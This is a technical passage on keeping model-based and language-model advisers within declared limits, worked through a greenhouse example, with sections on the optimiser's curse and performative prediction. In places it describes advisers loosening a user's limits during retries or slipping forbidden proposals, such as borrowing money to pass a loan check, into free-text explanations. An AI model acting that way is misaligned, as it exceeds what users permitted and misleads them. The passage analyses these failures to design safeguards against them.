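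The 31.1% comes from another small fine-tuned model, so it is a poor guide to the best systems. Li and colleagues left out stronger commercial models such as GPT-5.4 because these problems were so easy for them that they would have made too few errors to study. The researchers expect such models to make structural mistakes on harder problems, but the 6,292 programs can't show how often.

### How a right answer hides a missing limit

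A program that is missing one of its limits can still find the right optimum if that limit doesn't affect the answer. Suppose the grower declares that temperature may only rise, by at most 3 °C, and the model writes −3 ≤ t ≤ 3 instead of 0 ≤ t ≤ 3. If we ignore the budget, the correct and faulty programs both propose t = 3 and f = 0.5, with a predicted gain of 17 kg, so the faulty program passes the usual test.

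Then a heatwave arrives, and each extra degree now reduces the yield by 1 kg. The correct program proposes t = 0, for a gain of 5 kg from the feed. The faulty one proposes cooling the greenhouse by 3 °C and predicts a gain of 8 kg. Someone who compared only the predicted gains would prefer the faulty program.

Li and colleagues list 83 types of error, and several correspond to parts of a declared action set. The greenhouse examples here are invented.

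| Part of the declaration | Type of error | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable variables | Missing legal-action set restrictions | The program may also switch on a humidifier |
| Permitted direction | Wrong sign domain | Temperature may fall as well as rise |
| Allowed range | Wrong value range | The cap on feed is 5 g/L |
| Joint limit | Wrong aggregation level | The program allows €8 for heating and another €8 for feed |
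| Hard limit | Softening a hard constraint | Exceeding the budget only lowers the score |

The first row matters most for an adviser, because a program with that error can propose a kind of action that nobody allowed. In vehicle routing, it might send a heavy lorry over a bridge closed to lorries. The study gives no frequency for this type, because the experts labelled the 6,292 results only by four broad kinds of error. At most, it accounts for the 571 results with constraint errors, plus any where a rule appears in the mathematics but is missing from the code, which the experts would have labelled as implementation errors.

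Li and colleagues also describe a routing error that can make a limit ineffective even when the program includes it. A program may have two sets of variables that both mean "this vehicle uses this road", with no constraint keeping them equal. Some constraints then apply to one set and some to the other, so the program can produce two inconsistent routes. If the ban on lorries applies to one set and the driver's directions come from the other, the driver can still be sent across the bridge.

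### Testing the program's limits

The solver can find many of these errors if someone changes what it optimises. For each declared limit g(a) ≤ c, where a is the proposal, it can maximise g over the proposals that the program allows. A maximum above c means that the program is looser than the declaration. If no maximum exceeds its c, every plan the program can produce is permitted, because a forbidden plan would have to break at least one limit.

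The greenhouse has five limits, so this takes five runs. The lowest temperature change should be 0, but the faulty program gives −3. The highest cost should be €8, but a program with separate budgets gives €10. The runs can also reveal limits that are too tight, such as when a misplaced decimal point makes the highest feed change 0.05 instead of 0.5.

The test assumes that the program's variables mean the same as those in the declaration, so it would miss the lorry if it checked only the variables that obey the ban. It also needs a correct declaration that software can read. A grower who has one can check every proposal directly against it as well, but the five runs reveal the error before the heatwave.

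Without such a declaration, someone has to compare the program with the original description, and a language model can help. Li and colleagues built OptArgus, a detector in which several specialised prompts examine the objective, variables, constraints and code. They compared it with a single prompt that does the whole job:

| | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs with no false alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
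| Planted errors whose exact type it names first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| F1 score for constraint errors in real outputs | 0.504 | 0.579 |

The F1 score combines missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. OptArgus is clearly better than the single prompt, but its score of 0.579 is too low to rely on it as the only check. It is better suited to pointing a human reviewer to suspicious lines.

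A detector like this can still block programs automatically if it cannot approve them. Handschuh and colleagues call a similar arrangement "Fail-Safe Union". Several sources each give a verdict, a model's verdict can only make the result stricter, and a missing verdict counts as a reason for caution. A mistaken detector would then block some of the grower's good programs, about one in seven at OptArgus's rate of false alarms, but it could never let through a program that the written rules reject.

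### Retries that loosen the limits

The best time to catch a wrong limit is before the model writes any code. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) presents a tool that interviews the user about a planning problem, one question at a time, and then shows a summary of the objective, the variables the program may choose, and the constraints. The user can correct the summary before another step turns it into code. A grower has a fair chance of noticing a wrong range, such as "temperature change: −3 to 3 °C", in a short summary.

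The tool then runs the code. If the solver crashes, finds no possible plan, or finds that the score can rise without limit, the tool sends the problem back to the language model for another attempt. If the greenhouse program lacked both the cap on temperature and the budget, the tool would send it back, because each extra degree would add to the score. If it lacked only the cap, the budget would still limit warming to 8 °C, so the solver would return a plan and the tool would accept it. The tool would also accept a lower bound of −3 instead of 0.

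Retrying when no plan is possible also carries a risk. If limits contradict each other, like the earlier thermostat's step limit and minimum, even a correct program has no solution. The retry loop treats this as a possible coding mistake, and the model could easily "fix" it by loosening a limit. The grower would then receive a plan without being told that her limits conflicted.

ORPilot reached 75% accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial planning problems, and 46% with the older GPT-4o. A better model evidently helps a lot, but a quarter of the answers were still wrong with Sonnet 4.6.

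ORPilot can also store a planning problem in a structured file that lists variables, bounds and constraints. Ordinary software can then turn the file into solver code without a language model. It could be safer for the grower to write the limits in this file and the model to write only the objective and the rest of the structure, so that retries can't change her limits. This works if she knows the variables in advance, as she does in a greenhouse. For a new problem, the model may have to draft the limits too. Handschuh and colleagues use software to test model-drafted rules on example cases, and a person then decides whether to adopt them.

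### Measuring how often models break limits

Errors in templates and programs show how well a model writes limits down, but not how well it obeys limits stated by someone else.

If an adviser has numeric limits, a developer can directly measure how often the model stays within them. The developer gives the model the same requests with the limits only in the prompt, then with the output format added, then with the checker added too. Each reply should be recorded before any correction. The share of these replies that break a limit shows how much the system depends on the checker and how often its final output is a correction or a fallback. If a third of the replies break a limit, the fallback may end up running the greenhouse a third of the time.

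A short test can't establish that a prompt alone is enough. A model that breaks a limit 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent tests without a violation. A traffic adviser that makes a recommendation every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day, and at a 1% violation rate about 86 of them would break a limit. Test requests should also resemble the difficult cases, such as a heatwave or a supplier's leaflet that contradicts the cap, because a model may keep to a limit when nothing in the request favours exceeding it.

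### What the explanation can suggest

Both the network adviser and the traffic adviser write explanations in free text. The greenhouse adviser might reply with t = 3 and f = 0.25, which satisfies every limit, and add, "Warming will dry the air, so run a humidifier overnight." The declaration doesn't allow it to set humidity. The sentence has no effect if a machine reads only the two numbers, but a grower who reads the whole reply receives an out-of-bounds proposal that no check on those numbers could have stopped.

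The suggestion about the humidifier may be a good one, but others are not. A lender might bar its adviser from proposing changes to an applicant's bank balance, because a balance raised with borrowed money is weak evidence that the applicant will repay. The adviser could still enter "raise salary by $10,000" in the permitted field and then mention in the explanation that some people ask a relative for a short loan. Having a person carry out the proposals normally adds a safeguard, but here it makes the problem worse, because a person can act on any sentence, while a machine acts only on the fields it reads.

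The model's explanation can also differ from the final action. In Shi's design, the model writes its explanation before the safety filter runs. If the filter cuts an extension from 30 seconds to 20, the operator still sees an argument for 30 seconds. The system should at least show the operator that the filter changed the recommendation.

Demirel and colleagues require the network adviser's justification to cite figures from the data it received, such as the requirement and the measured average, and log each one for checking. Software can easily confirm that the figures are right, but confirming that the text proposes nothing else is much harder. Shi's proposed measure of explanation quality has the same gap. It tests whether an explanation is consistent with the traffic and the final action, and advice to send a police officer to the junction could be consistent with both.

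The rule engine that Handschuh and colleagues use can check whether a reply contains a required word, such as the decision the rules reached. This catches an explanation that omits the decision, but a simple search for "approved" would also accept "not approved". In their stricter pattern, "Model Selects, Rules Write", the model picks passages from an approved collection and writes wording around them, while the rules insert the passages and values word for word. For the greenhouse, the grower could go further by letting the model choose only from a list of prewritten reasons, such as "cold night forecast" or "feed below target". The model then couldn't misstate the decision in its own wording, but its explanations also couldn't mention anything she hadn't foreseen.

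If she wants to hear about the humidifier, she can give the model a separate field for ideas outside its limits. The software would never send that field to a machine. It would show her the idea as a request to change the declaration, separately from advice she can act on immediately. The model could still put such an idea in the wrong field, so someone who knows what the declaration allows needs to read any remaining free text.

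## Model errors that permitted proposals can exploit

Checking an adviser's reply against the declaration can catch a stray suggestion about a humidifier, but not a wrong forecast. Suppose the grower now cares only about yield, so the adviser's objective leaves out no harm. A proposal can still obey every declared limit and reduce the yield if the world model is wrong about what a change does.

### A wrong response curve

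The greenhouse model predicts that each extra gram of feed per litre adds 10 kg, regardless of the feed's current strength. Suppose that a change of f g/L actually adds 10f − 40f² kg, because strong feed damages roots. If the grower's records contain only changes of up to 0.05 g/L, the model's predictions for them are off by at most 0.1 kg, so a test against those records would not reveal the error.

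| Change in feed (g/L) | Predicted gain (kg) | True gain (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −50 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 |

The adviser proposes t = 3 and f = 0.5, as before, and predicts a gain of 17 kg. The actual gain is 7 kg, because warming the greenhouse adds 12 kg and changing the feed loses 5 kg. The grower would have gained more by warming the greenhouse without changing the feed. The best permitted plan is t = 3 with f = 0.125, which gains about 12.6 kg.

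The model's error is 40f², so halving the cap on feed cuts the error at the cap to a quarter. With a cap of 0.25 g/L the feed change does no harm, and with a lower cap it helps. The €8 budget from an earlier section limited feed to the same amount, so it would have prevented this loss even though the grower set it to save money.

The error is largest at f = −1, where the true loss is five times the predicted one. That error is harmless because the search never proposes a change with a predicted loss of yield. Errors matter only for changes that are predicted to raise yield.

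The grower may not notice that anything went wrong, since her yield still rises by 7 kg. If she compares the harvest with the prediction, she will see a shortfall of 10 kg but won't know the cause, because the adviser changed temperature and feed in the same week. She would have to change one at a time to find out.

### A missing causal path

Suppose the feed formula is right, but the supplier fitted the temperature effect to data from a demonstration greenhouse with an automatic humidifier, where each degree of warming added 4 kg. The grower has no humidifier, so each degree lowers her humidity by 2 percentage points. Suppose each point lost reduces her yield by 2.5 kg. Warming then changes her yield by 4 − 5 = −1 kg per degree. The adviser predicts that the permitted 3 °C of warming will add 12 kg, but the grower loses 3 kg.

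The model omits the effect that temperature has on yield by changing humidity. More data from the demonstration greenhouse would not reveal this effect, because humidity never varied there. The declaration permits only increases in temperature, so it allows the harmful changes and rules out the slight cooling that would have helped.

The grower can find this error sooner than the wrong feed curve because she already has a humidity sensor. The model predicts no change in humidity, so she can see from a 6-point fall in the first warm week, without waiting for the harvest, that an arrow is missing.

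### A correlation mistaken for an effect

In the earlier example of warm, sunny weeks, the records link each degree of warmth to 4 kg of extra yield. Suppose sunlight accounts for 3 of those 4 kg, so a degree of heating adds only 1 kg. With the €8 budget, the adviser still spends on heating first and proposes t = 3 and f = 0.25, which gains 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 kg. The better plan, t = 2 and f = 0.5, gains 7 kg.

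More records of the same kind would make the figure of 4 more precise but no closer to 1. To correct it, the grower would need to set the heating by coin toss for some weeks, so that heating is no longer correlated with sunshine.

Large learned models can make a version of this mistake that is harder to spot. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, study models that predict what a robot or simulated agent will see next after a given action. In one training task, Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target. Whenever the agent is far from the block, the recorded action moves it closer. A model can therefore predict the records well by learning this habit and ignoring the action it receives. In symbols, it learns

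T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da,

the average result of whatever the old policy π usually did in state s, instead of T(s′ | s, a), the result of action a. When the researchers supplied other actions in such states, the predictions responded less than they should have. Luo and colleagues found the same fault in their early cooling networks, whose forecasts often ignored the proposed settings.

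In their survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that produce plausible futures from models that predict how interventions change those futures. They stress that a plausible prediction does not show that the model captures the effect of an action.

### The optimiser's curse

A model can also mislead an adviser even when its predictions are right on average. Suppose the prediction for each option is as likely to be too high as too low. The option with the highest prediction is more likely to be one whose prediction is too high, so the chosen option tends to turn out worse than predicted. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

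Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let vᵢ be the true value of option i and eᵢ its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate c, for chosen, and the truly best option b. Then

e_c − v_c ≥ e_c − v_b ≥ e_b − v_b.

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than c. If the estimates are right on average, e_b − v_b averages zero. The overestimate for the chosen option, e_c − v_c, therefore averages zero or more.

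Its size depends on the number of options. The table applies to equally good options whose errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. The last column is for errors with a standard deviation of 2 kg.

| Options | Expected overestimate (standard deviations) | In the greenhouse (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

A declaration that cuts the options from 100 to 10 reduces the expected overestimate by only about two-fifths. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove a more general limit. For errors that average zero and are rarely very large, the expected overestimate from N options is at most 2σ√(ln N), where σ measures the size of the errors. They also show that the overestimate can grow at that rate.

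The expected overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. If three options have true values spaced one standard deviation apart, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations, and the search picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Errors that options share also matter less. If every prediction is 5 kg too high, the grower will get 5 kg less than predicted whichever option she picks, but the ranking is still right.

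A disappointing result doesn't necessarily mean the choice was bad. If 100 plans are equally good, it makes no difference which one the adviser picks. The curse does damage when the model predicts some options more accurately than others. Suppose the grower has used one plan for years and knows that it gains 10 kg, give or take half a kilogram. The adviser also considers ten untried plans that would each gain 8 kg, but its predictions for them are typically off by 4 kg. On average, the best-looking untried plan has a predicted gain of about 14 kg. At least one of the ten is predicted to beat the familiar plan about 97% of the time, so the grower almost always switches and gains 2 kg less than the familiar plan would have given.

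When an adviser can change several variables at once instead of choosing from a separate list of options, as with the greenhouse formula, errors add up across the variables. Suppose a variable has no effect on yield, but the model estimates its effect with a standard error of 1 kg per unit. If the declaration allows a change of one unit either way, the search picks whichever direction the model wrongly predicts will raise yield, and the predicted gain averages 0.8 kg. With 20 such variables, the adviser predicts an average gain of 16 kg from changes that have no effect. Halving every range would halve this figure, and so would permitting only one direction for each variable.

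### Correcting the predictions

Smith and Winkler recommend mixing each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand:

corrected estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here τ is how much the true values of such options usually vary and σ is the size of the model's errors. If the grower expects untried plans to gain 8 kg, give or take 2 kg, then w = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. The prediction of 14 kg shrinks to 9.2 kg, which makes the familiar plan the better choice.

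Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probabilities. One answer, from hierarchical Bayesian analysis, is to estimate the prior from the whole group of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, notes that its writer's article and Smith and Winkler's both took this approach. It works if the options resemble one another, but an adviser may be considering an option quite unlike any on record.

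Ben-Haim's alternative is to choose the plan that can tolerate the largest error and still deliver a required minimum. If the grower needs 8 kg, the untried plan can fall short of its predicted yield by (14 − 8)/4 = 1.5 times its typical error, while the familiar one can fall short by (10 − 8)/0.5 = 4 times, so she should keep the familiar plan. If she needed 12 kg, the familiar plan couldn't deliver it, and the rule would favour the untried one. This method doesn't need a prior, but it still requires a fair idea of how large the errors are.

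### Searching for the model's mistakes

The calculation with 100 options assumes the errors are random. A search that follows a model's gradient is worse, because it moves towards higher predictions even where the model has little data. *Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* (2025) calls this model exploitation. A model may wrongly predict very high values in a region with few samples, which draws the optimiser there. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) adds that the errors compound as each step takes the search further from the data.

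A model with high average accuracy can still lead an adviser to propose a terrible plan. Ma and Zhao prove that a model can have an R², the usual measure of fit, arbitrarily close to perfect and still rank the worst option first. For example, a model could be right about 9,999 plans and greatly overrate one terrible plan. Now suppose a model badly overrates 1% of plans. If the adviser considers one random plan, the chance that it is badly overrated is 1%. If the adviser considers 100 random plans and picks the one with the highest prediction, the chance can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

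The risk can also be zero, depending on which options the model overrates. Ma and Zhao tested this on tasks such as choosing the settings of a machine-learning program, where they had already measured the true result of every option. They trained two models in the same way. On random options, one model overrated 24.7% by more than the tolerance, and the other overrated 25.2%. When each model picked the option it rated highest out of 1,000, the first model's choice was never overrated by that much, and the second's always was.

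In another test, a model trained only on below-average settings picked one with a predicted score of 0.43. Its true score was 0.34, which fell short of the best available setting by 38% of the range of scores. The paper also cites a case from materials research in which an autonomous laboratory, guided by a model's rankings, reported dozens of new compounds. Researchers who re-examined the evidence concluded that most were misidentified or already known.

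Ma and Zhao recommend testing the model on its own top picks. The tester repeatedly draws a set of options, lets the model choose one, and measures the true value of the choice. About 300 such tests can establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the choices are badly overrated. The tests are quick when a computer can measure the result, but a grower who harvests once a week would need almost six years. The result also applies to only one trained model, so a controller that retrains daily, like BCOOLER, would have to repeat the tests every day.

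The measurements also have to come from the real system. If the software counts its own predictions as evidence, its calculated confidence in a wrong choice can rise to certainty without any measurement. For example, using the straight-line greenhouse model to check whether f = 0.5 will reduce the yield repeats the model's original error.

### Conservative objective models

Another approach is to train the model to be pessimistic about unfamiliar options. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, proposed an early and influential version. It works for offline problems, where the adviser has a fixed set of records and can't run new trials:

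1. Start from a recorded design and take 50 small steps in whatever direction raises the model's prediction. This finds a design that the model may be overrating.
2. Adjust the model to lower its prediction for that design, raise its predictions for recorded designs, and keep fitting the recorded results.
3. Repeat these two steps throughout training.
4. To make a proposal, start from the best recorded design and take 50 steps on the finished model.

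The quantity that training minimises is

α × (average prediction at the designs found − average prediction at recorded designs) + ½ × average squared error on the records.

The weight α sets the degree of pessimism. If it is too small, the model still overrates unfamiliar designs, and if it is too large, the search never moves beyond the recorded designs. In the greenhouse, a conservative model might still predict gains for feed up to 0.1 g/L, close to the recorded changes, and losses beyond that. The adviser would then propose f = 0.1, which actually gains 0.6 kg instead of losing 5 kg.

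Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α and under several assumptions about the true function and the network, the average prediction for the designs the search finds is no higher than their average true value. The model may still overestimate the value of individual proposals, because the result covers only the average.

They tested the method on seven design problems. Their headline scores take the best of 128 proposals, which suits a laboratory that can build and test 128 designs. An adviser whose first proposal goes straight to a machine is better judged by the median proposal. The table gives median scores for six of the tasks:

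| Task | Best recorded design | Ordinary model | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot's body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopping robot's controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| DNA sequence (UTR) | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| DNA sequence (TF Bind 8) | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |

Making the model pessimistic greatly improved its proposals on the three robot tasks, where the ordinary model's typical proposal was far worse than the best design already on record. The ordinary model did better than the conservative one on the superconductor and TF Bind 8 tasks. On three of the six tasks, the conservative model's typical proposal was also worse than the best recorded design, so a cautious user would have done better by reusing that design.

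Training a model to be pessimistic doesn't guarantee that it will be pessimistic enough. Ma and Zhao trained two models in the same conservative way and used random options to estimate how often each would overrate its choice. When the models picked from 100 options, one overrated its choices no more often than estimated, but the other overrated 30% of its choices, compared with an estimate of 11.6%.

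### Later methods

Researchers have kept the idea of a cautious prediction but increasingly check each proposal separately. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, lets any optimiser make proposals and then calculates a lower bound for each one:

bound = μ − qσ.

Here μ is the predicted value and σ is the model's uncertainty. To find q, the method sets aside some records and measures how far the model overestimated each one, in units of σ. It gives more weight to records with high predictions, because the optimiser's proposals also have high predictions, and chooses q to cover about 90% of the weighted cases. If the greenhouse adviser predicts 17 kg with an uncertainty of 4 kg and q is 2, the bound is 9 kg, so a grower who requires at least 10 kg would reject the plan. If the records can't support any bound, the method does not certify the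 proposal.

Choi tested this on an artificial problem where every proposal lay outside the range of the data. The model predicted that every proposal would reach the target, but only 41% did. The method certified 16.7% of the proposals, and fewer than 0.5% were false acceptances. A standard version without the weights had a false-acceptance rate of 22.7%.

Choi's test favoured the method in one respect, by giving it the correct weighting. Estimating the weighting from the data made most of the bounds useless. The guarantee also covers only a single new proposal, not the whole group that passes. It assumes that a design leads to the same results whether it appears in old records or the adviser proposes it. That assumption is false in the greenhouse example, because recorded warm weeks were usually sunny and a heated week may not be. The method could therefore certify a plan that depends on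 sunlight that won't be there.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the model to rank options correctly instead of predicting exact values. This makes sense because a model whose predictions are 100 kg too high for every plan still leads to the right choice. In their own tests, the method beat twenty earlier ones. They also show that if the best designs lie far enough from the recorded ones, no method that relies on the records alone can avoid over-optimistic proposals. Other methods, described in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), learn to generate promising designs directly instead of optimising a predicted score, but they too learn only from the records.

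### Data coverage and human permission

All of these methods tend to keep proposals near the data, and an engineer can also do this with an explicit limit. A coverage limit permits a proposal only if enough similar cases are on record. It resembles a declared action set, and software can calculate it without asking anyone, so it may look like a substitute. But it reflects what the model has seen, while a declaration reflects what people will accept. In the greenhouse, the two can disagree in both directions:

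| | Records cover it | Records don't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Grower permits it | Warming by 1 °C | Raising feed by 0.5 g/L |
| Grower forbids it | Cooling by 2 °C, which she used to do to save fuel | Warming by 30 °C |

A declaration alone would allow the feed increase that loses 5 kg. A coverage limit alone would allow the change of birthplace in the earlier visa example and also the cooling, since the records include many cold weeks. An adviser should therefore apply both limits and report which one excluded a proposal. More data can remedy missing coverage, but it should not override a refusal of permission.

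The data must cover combinations of values, not only each value separately. Suppose the grower's records include warm weeks with weak feed and cool weeks with strong feed. Then t = 3 and f = 0.5 each lie within the recorded range, but no week had both. Nam and colleagues built eight test tasks of this kind, in which every state and action was familiar but the combinations were rare in training. Checking each variable against its own range in the data would not have ruled out any of these tasks, yet several types of world model predicted and planned worse on them. Models that received the exact positions of objects instead of images also did worse, so errors in processing images do not fully explain the result.

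Even good coverage of combinations protects only against errors caused by a lack of data. Thousands of records of warming by 3 °C from the demonstration greenhouse would not have shown what happens without a humidifier. Records from sunny weeks likewise cover warm temperatures very well.

A coverage limit can also loosen by itself. If the adviser proposes the strongest feed on record each week, and each result is added to the records, the limit may move outwards a little every time. A declared range around a fixed baseline stops this drift.

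A proposal that is permitted but not covered is a good candidate for an experiment. The grower could raise the feed by 0.2 g/L in one of two matching greenhouses and change nothing else. The straight-line model predicts that the treated greenhouse will yield 2 kg more per week, but the true difference is 0.4 kg. If each greenhouse's weekly harvest varies by about 2 kg for unrelated reasons, she would need roughly three months to tell those two figures apart. The trial is slow but doesn't reduce her yield, whereas following the adviser's original proposal for three months would yield 5 kg a week less than warming alone.

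## When the world changes and the model does not

The wrong feed curve and the missing humidifier were errors from the start. A world model can also be right when the grower installs it and become wrong later because conditions change. The change may be drift, which would have happened anyway, or feedback, which happens because people follow the advice. The declared limits can go out of date too, since someone chose them for the old conditions.

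### A hot season

Suppose feed stays unchanged and the greenhouse model is right about temperature during the cool months, when each added degree raises yield by 4 kg a week. In the hot season, each added degree lowers yield by 4 kg a week. The fixed model still recommends t = 3 and predicts a weekly gain of 12 kg, but the grower loses 12 kg. The proposal obeys every limit, even though the forecast is wrong by 24 kg a week.

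An engineer now corrects the model, so that it predicts a change of −4t. Suppose the grower owns a cooling unit, and that cooling by 3 °C would add 12 kg. The declaration she wrote in winter allows temperature only to rise, so the best permitted proposal is no change.

| | Temperature may only rise, by up to 3 °C | Temperature may rise or fall by up to 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Warm by 3 °C, lose 12 kg | Warm by 3 °C, lose 12 kg |
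| Corrected model | No change, gain nothing | Cool by 3 °C, gain 12 kg |

Correcting the model stops the loss, but getting the gain also requires a new rule. Changing only the rule has no effect, because the old model leads to a recommendation of warming under either rule.

Some kinds of limit work better than others when the seasons change. If the grower had instead declared a maximum thermostat setting of 24 °C, the old model could have warmed the greenhouse by only 1 °C from its summer temperature of 23 °C, losing 4 kg.

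### Telling drift from feedback

The weather would have changed whether or not the grower followed any advice. As an example of feedback, suppose salts from the stronger feed build up in the soil, so that the extra 0.5 g/L adds 5 kg in the first week but nothing by the tenth.

She can't distinguish this from drift, such as a change in the fertiliser she buys, by looking at the harvest alone. To find out, she can try the stronger feed for a week in a second greenhouse that has not followed the advice. A 5 kg gain there would mean that weeks of strong feed have used up the benefit in the first greenhouse. If the second greenhouse gains nothing either, the cause is probably something the two share.

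The answer affects what she should do next. A corrected model may stay correct for a while after drift, but after feedback, its new advice can change the greenhouse again if she follows it.

### Performative prediction

Researchers call a prediction performative when using it changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field, which began with a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) is the data the world produces once the model is in use. Ordinary training finds the θ that does best on old data, but the model then has to work on D(θ).

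One of the survey's examples is a navigation app that directs drivers leaving a concert. To add some numbers, suppose there are 1,000 drivers. The main road always takes 30 minutes, and a side road takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every 25 cars on it. An app trained on quiet evenings predicts 10 minutes for the side road and sends everyone there, so the drive takes 50 minutes. After retraining on data from that evening, the app sends everyone down the main road. The side road is then empty, so after the next retraining the app sends everyone back to it.

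A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives no reason to change it. Here, that means sending 500 drivers each way, since both roads then take 30 minutes. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it produces. If the aim is the shortest average drive, the best split sends only 250 drivers down the side road. They take 20 minutes and everyone else takes 30, for an average of 27.5. Retraining would not keep this split, because the side road looks 10 minutes faster and the app would send more cars there.

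Advice that has stopped changing is therefore not necessarily the best advice. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is also much easier to check. An engineer can test whether a model is stable using only the data it produces, but must know how the world would respond to every other model to show that it is optimal.

Some performative effects disappear if the model includes the action. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank can correct for this by predicting the risk at each interest rate, just as a world model predicts the result of each intervention. It is harder to correct for customers who learn how the model works and change their payment habits to suit it.

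### The Lucas critique

Economists have long known a similar problem. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to past data can't reliably predict the effects of a new economic policy, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. Suppose a model predicts an outcome as

y = F(x, θ),

where x is the policy and θ describes how people respond to it. If the government chooses x by a rule λ, then θ depends on λ as well. An economist who estimates θ under the old rule and uses it to evaluate a new one will get the wrong answer.

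The textbook case is the Phillips curve, a past tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. A government might conclude that it can create jobs by accepting higher inflation. But once firms and workers expect the higher inflation, they allow for it when they set prices and wages, and the extra jobs may not appear.

An allowed range does little to prevent this kind of error. Inflation of 5% may appear many times in the records, so even a coverage limit would permit it. But in those records 5% came as a surprise, so they don't show what happens when a government aims for it every year.

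How often the critique matters in practice is disputed, and some econometricians later argued that it explains few of the forecasting failures that had occurred. It also applies only where people form expectations. Lettuces don't form expectations, so any feedback in the greenhouse has to work through something physical, such as salt in the soil.

### When a retrained model rejects people who took its advice

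*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when many people follow recourse advice and the organisation then retrains its model. Its main example is a company that screens applicants for software jobs. In past records, good applicants often have a master's degree in software engineering or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could therefore advise rejected applicants to get the degree or to be more active on GitHub.

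The degree teaches people software engineering. GitHub activity is mostly a result of skill, but some tools fake activity by submitting code every day. If enough applicants use these tools, activity no longer indicates skill. The retrained model may then give activity no weight and reject the people who followed the advice.

Let h(x) be the probability that someone with features x is qualified, and suppose the original model accepts everyone for whom h(x) reaches a threshold. Now suppose the best possible new model is fitted to a mixture of the original data and data on people who followed the advice. König and colleagues call the advice performatively valid if, whatever the proportions of the mixture, the new model still accepts every profile that the original accepted.

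The loan example from earlier sections can fail this test. Suppose the lender accepts anyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying, and 90 of 100 past borrowers with $30,000 in the bank repaid. The adviser tells refused applicants to reach that balance. They borrow the money from relatives, and only 40% of them repay. Once n of them have had loans, the repayment rate at that balance is

(90 + 0.4n) / (100 + n),

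which drops below 60% when n passes 150. The retrained model then refuses everyone with $30,000, including people who saved it themselves. The early followers got their loans, while later ones did the same thing for nothing.

König and colleagues prove that advice stays valid if, once you know a person's new features, knowing whether they acted on advice doesn't help you predict whether they are qualified. In the loan example it helps a great deal, because 90% of the savers repay and only 40% of those who borrow from relatives do. If there are no hidden common causes, the condition can fail in only two ways. The advice may change an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or such an effect may influence who gets advice or what the advice is.

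### Advice about a real cause can still fail

One of the paper's examples shows how the influence of an effect can spoil even advice that looks good. Half the applicants have a degree. Each applicant also has a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and those with a degree if it is above 0.45. The company accepts a profile if at least half of the people with it are qualified.

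| Degree | GitHub activity | Share qualified | Original decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | Reject |
| No | Yes | 100% | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | 55% | Accept |

In this example, everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified. The rejected applicants therefore all have autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they get a degree, about 18% of them (0.10/0.55) become qualified, because their autonomy is between 0.45 and 0.55.

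Suppose these people make up a fifth of the applicants with a degree in the new data. The share qualified is then 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 55%, or about 48%, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who had one all along and never needed advice. The same would happen if these people made up only about 14% of the applicants with a degree.

The degree raised the followers' chance of being qualified from 0 to 18%. The advice looked better than it was because 55% of people with degrees are qualified. An adviser that took the missing GitHub activity into account would have predicted 18% and, if it required at least a 50% chance of success, would not have recommended the degree.

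König and colleagues identify several conditions under which advice that changes only causes does stay valid:

- Neither the decision nor the advice depends on any effect of being qualified.
- The hidden influences change between one decision and the next. In the paper's example, a psychiatric patient applies to spend a day outside, and the weather and the examiner's questions differ from day to day.
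- The hidden influences persist, but a person's features reveal the same amount about them before and after the change. This is true, for example, of linear equations in which the hidden influences are simply added on.

### Experiments on retraining

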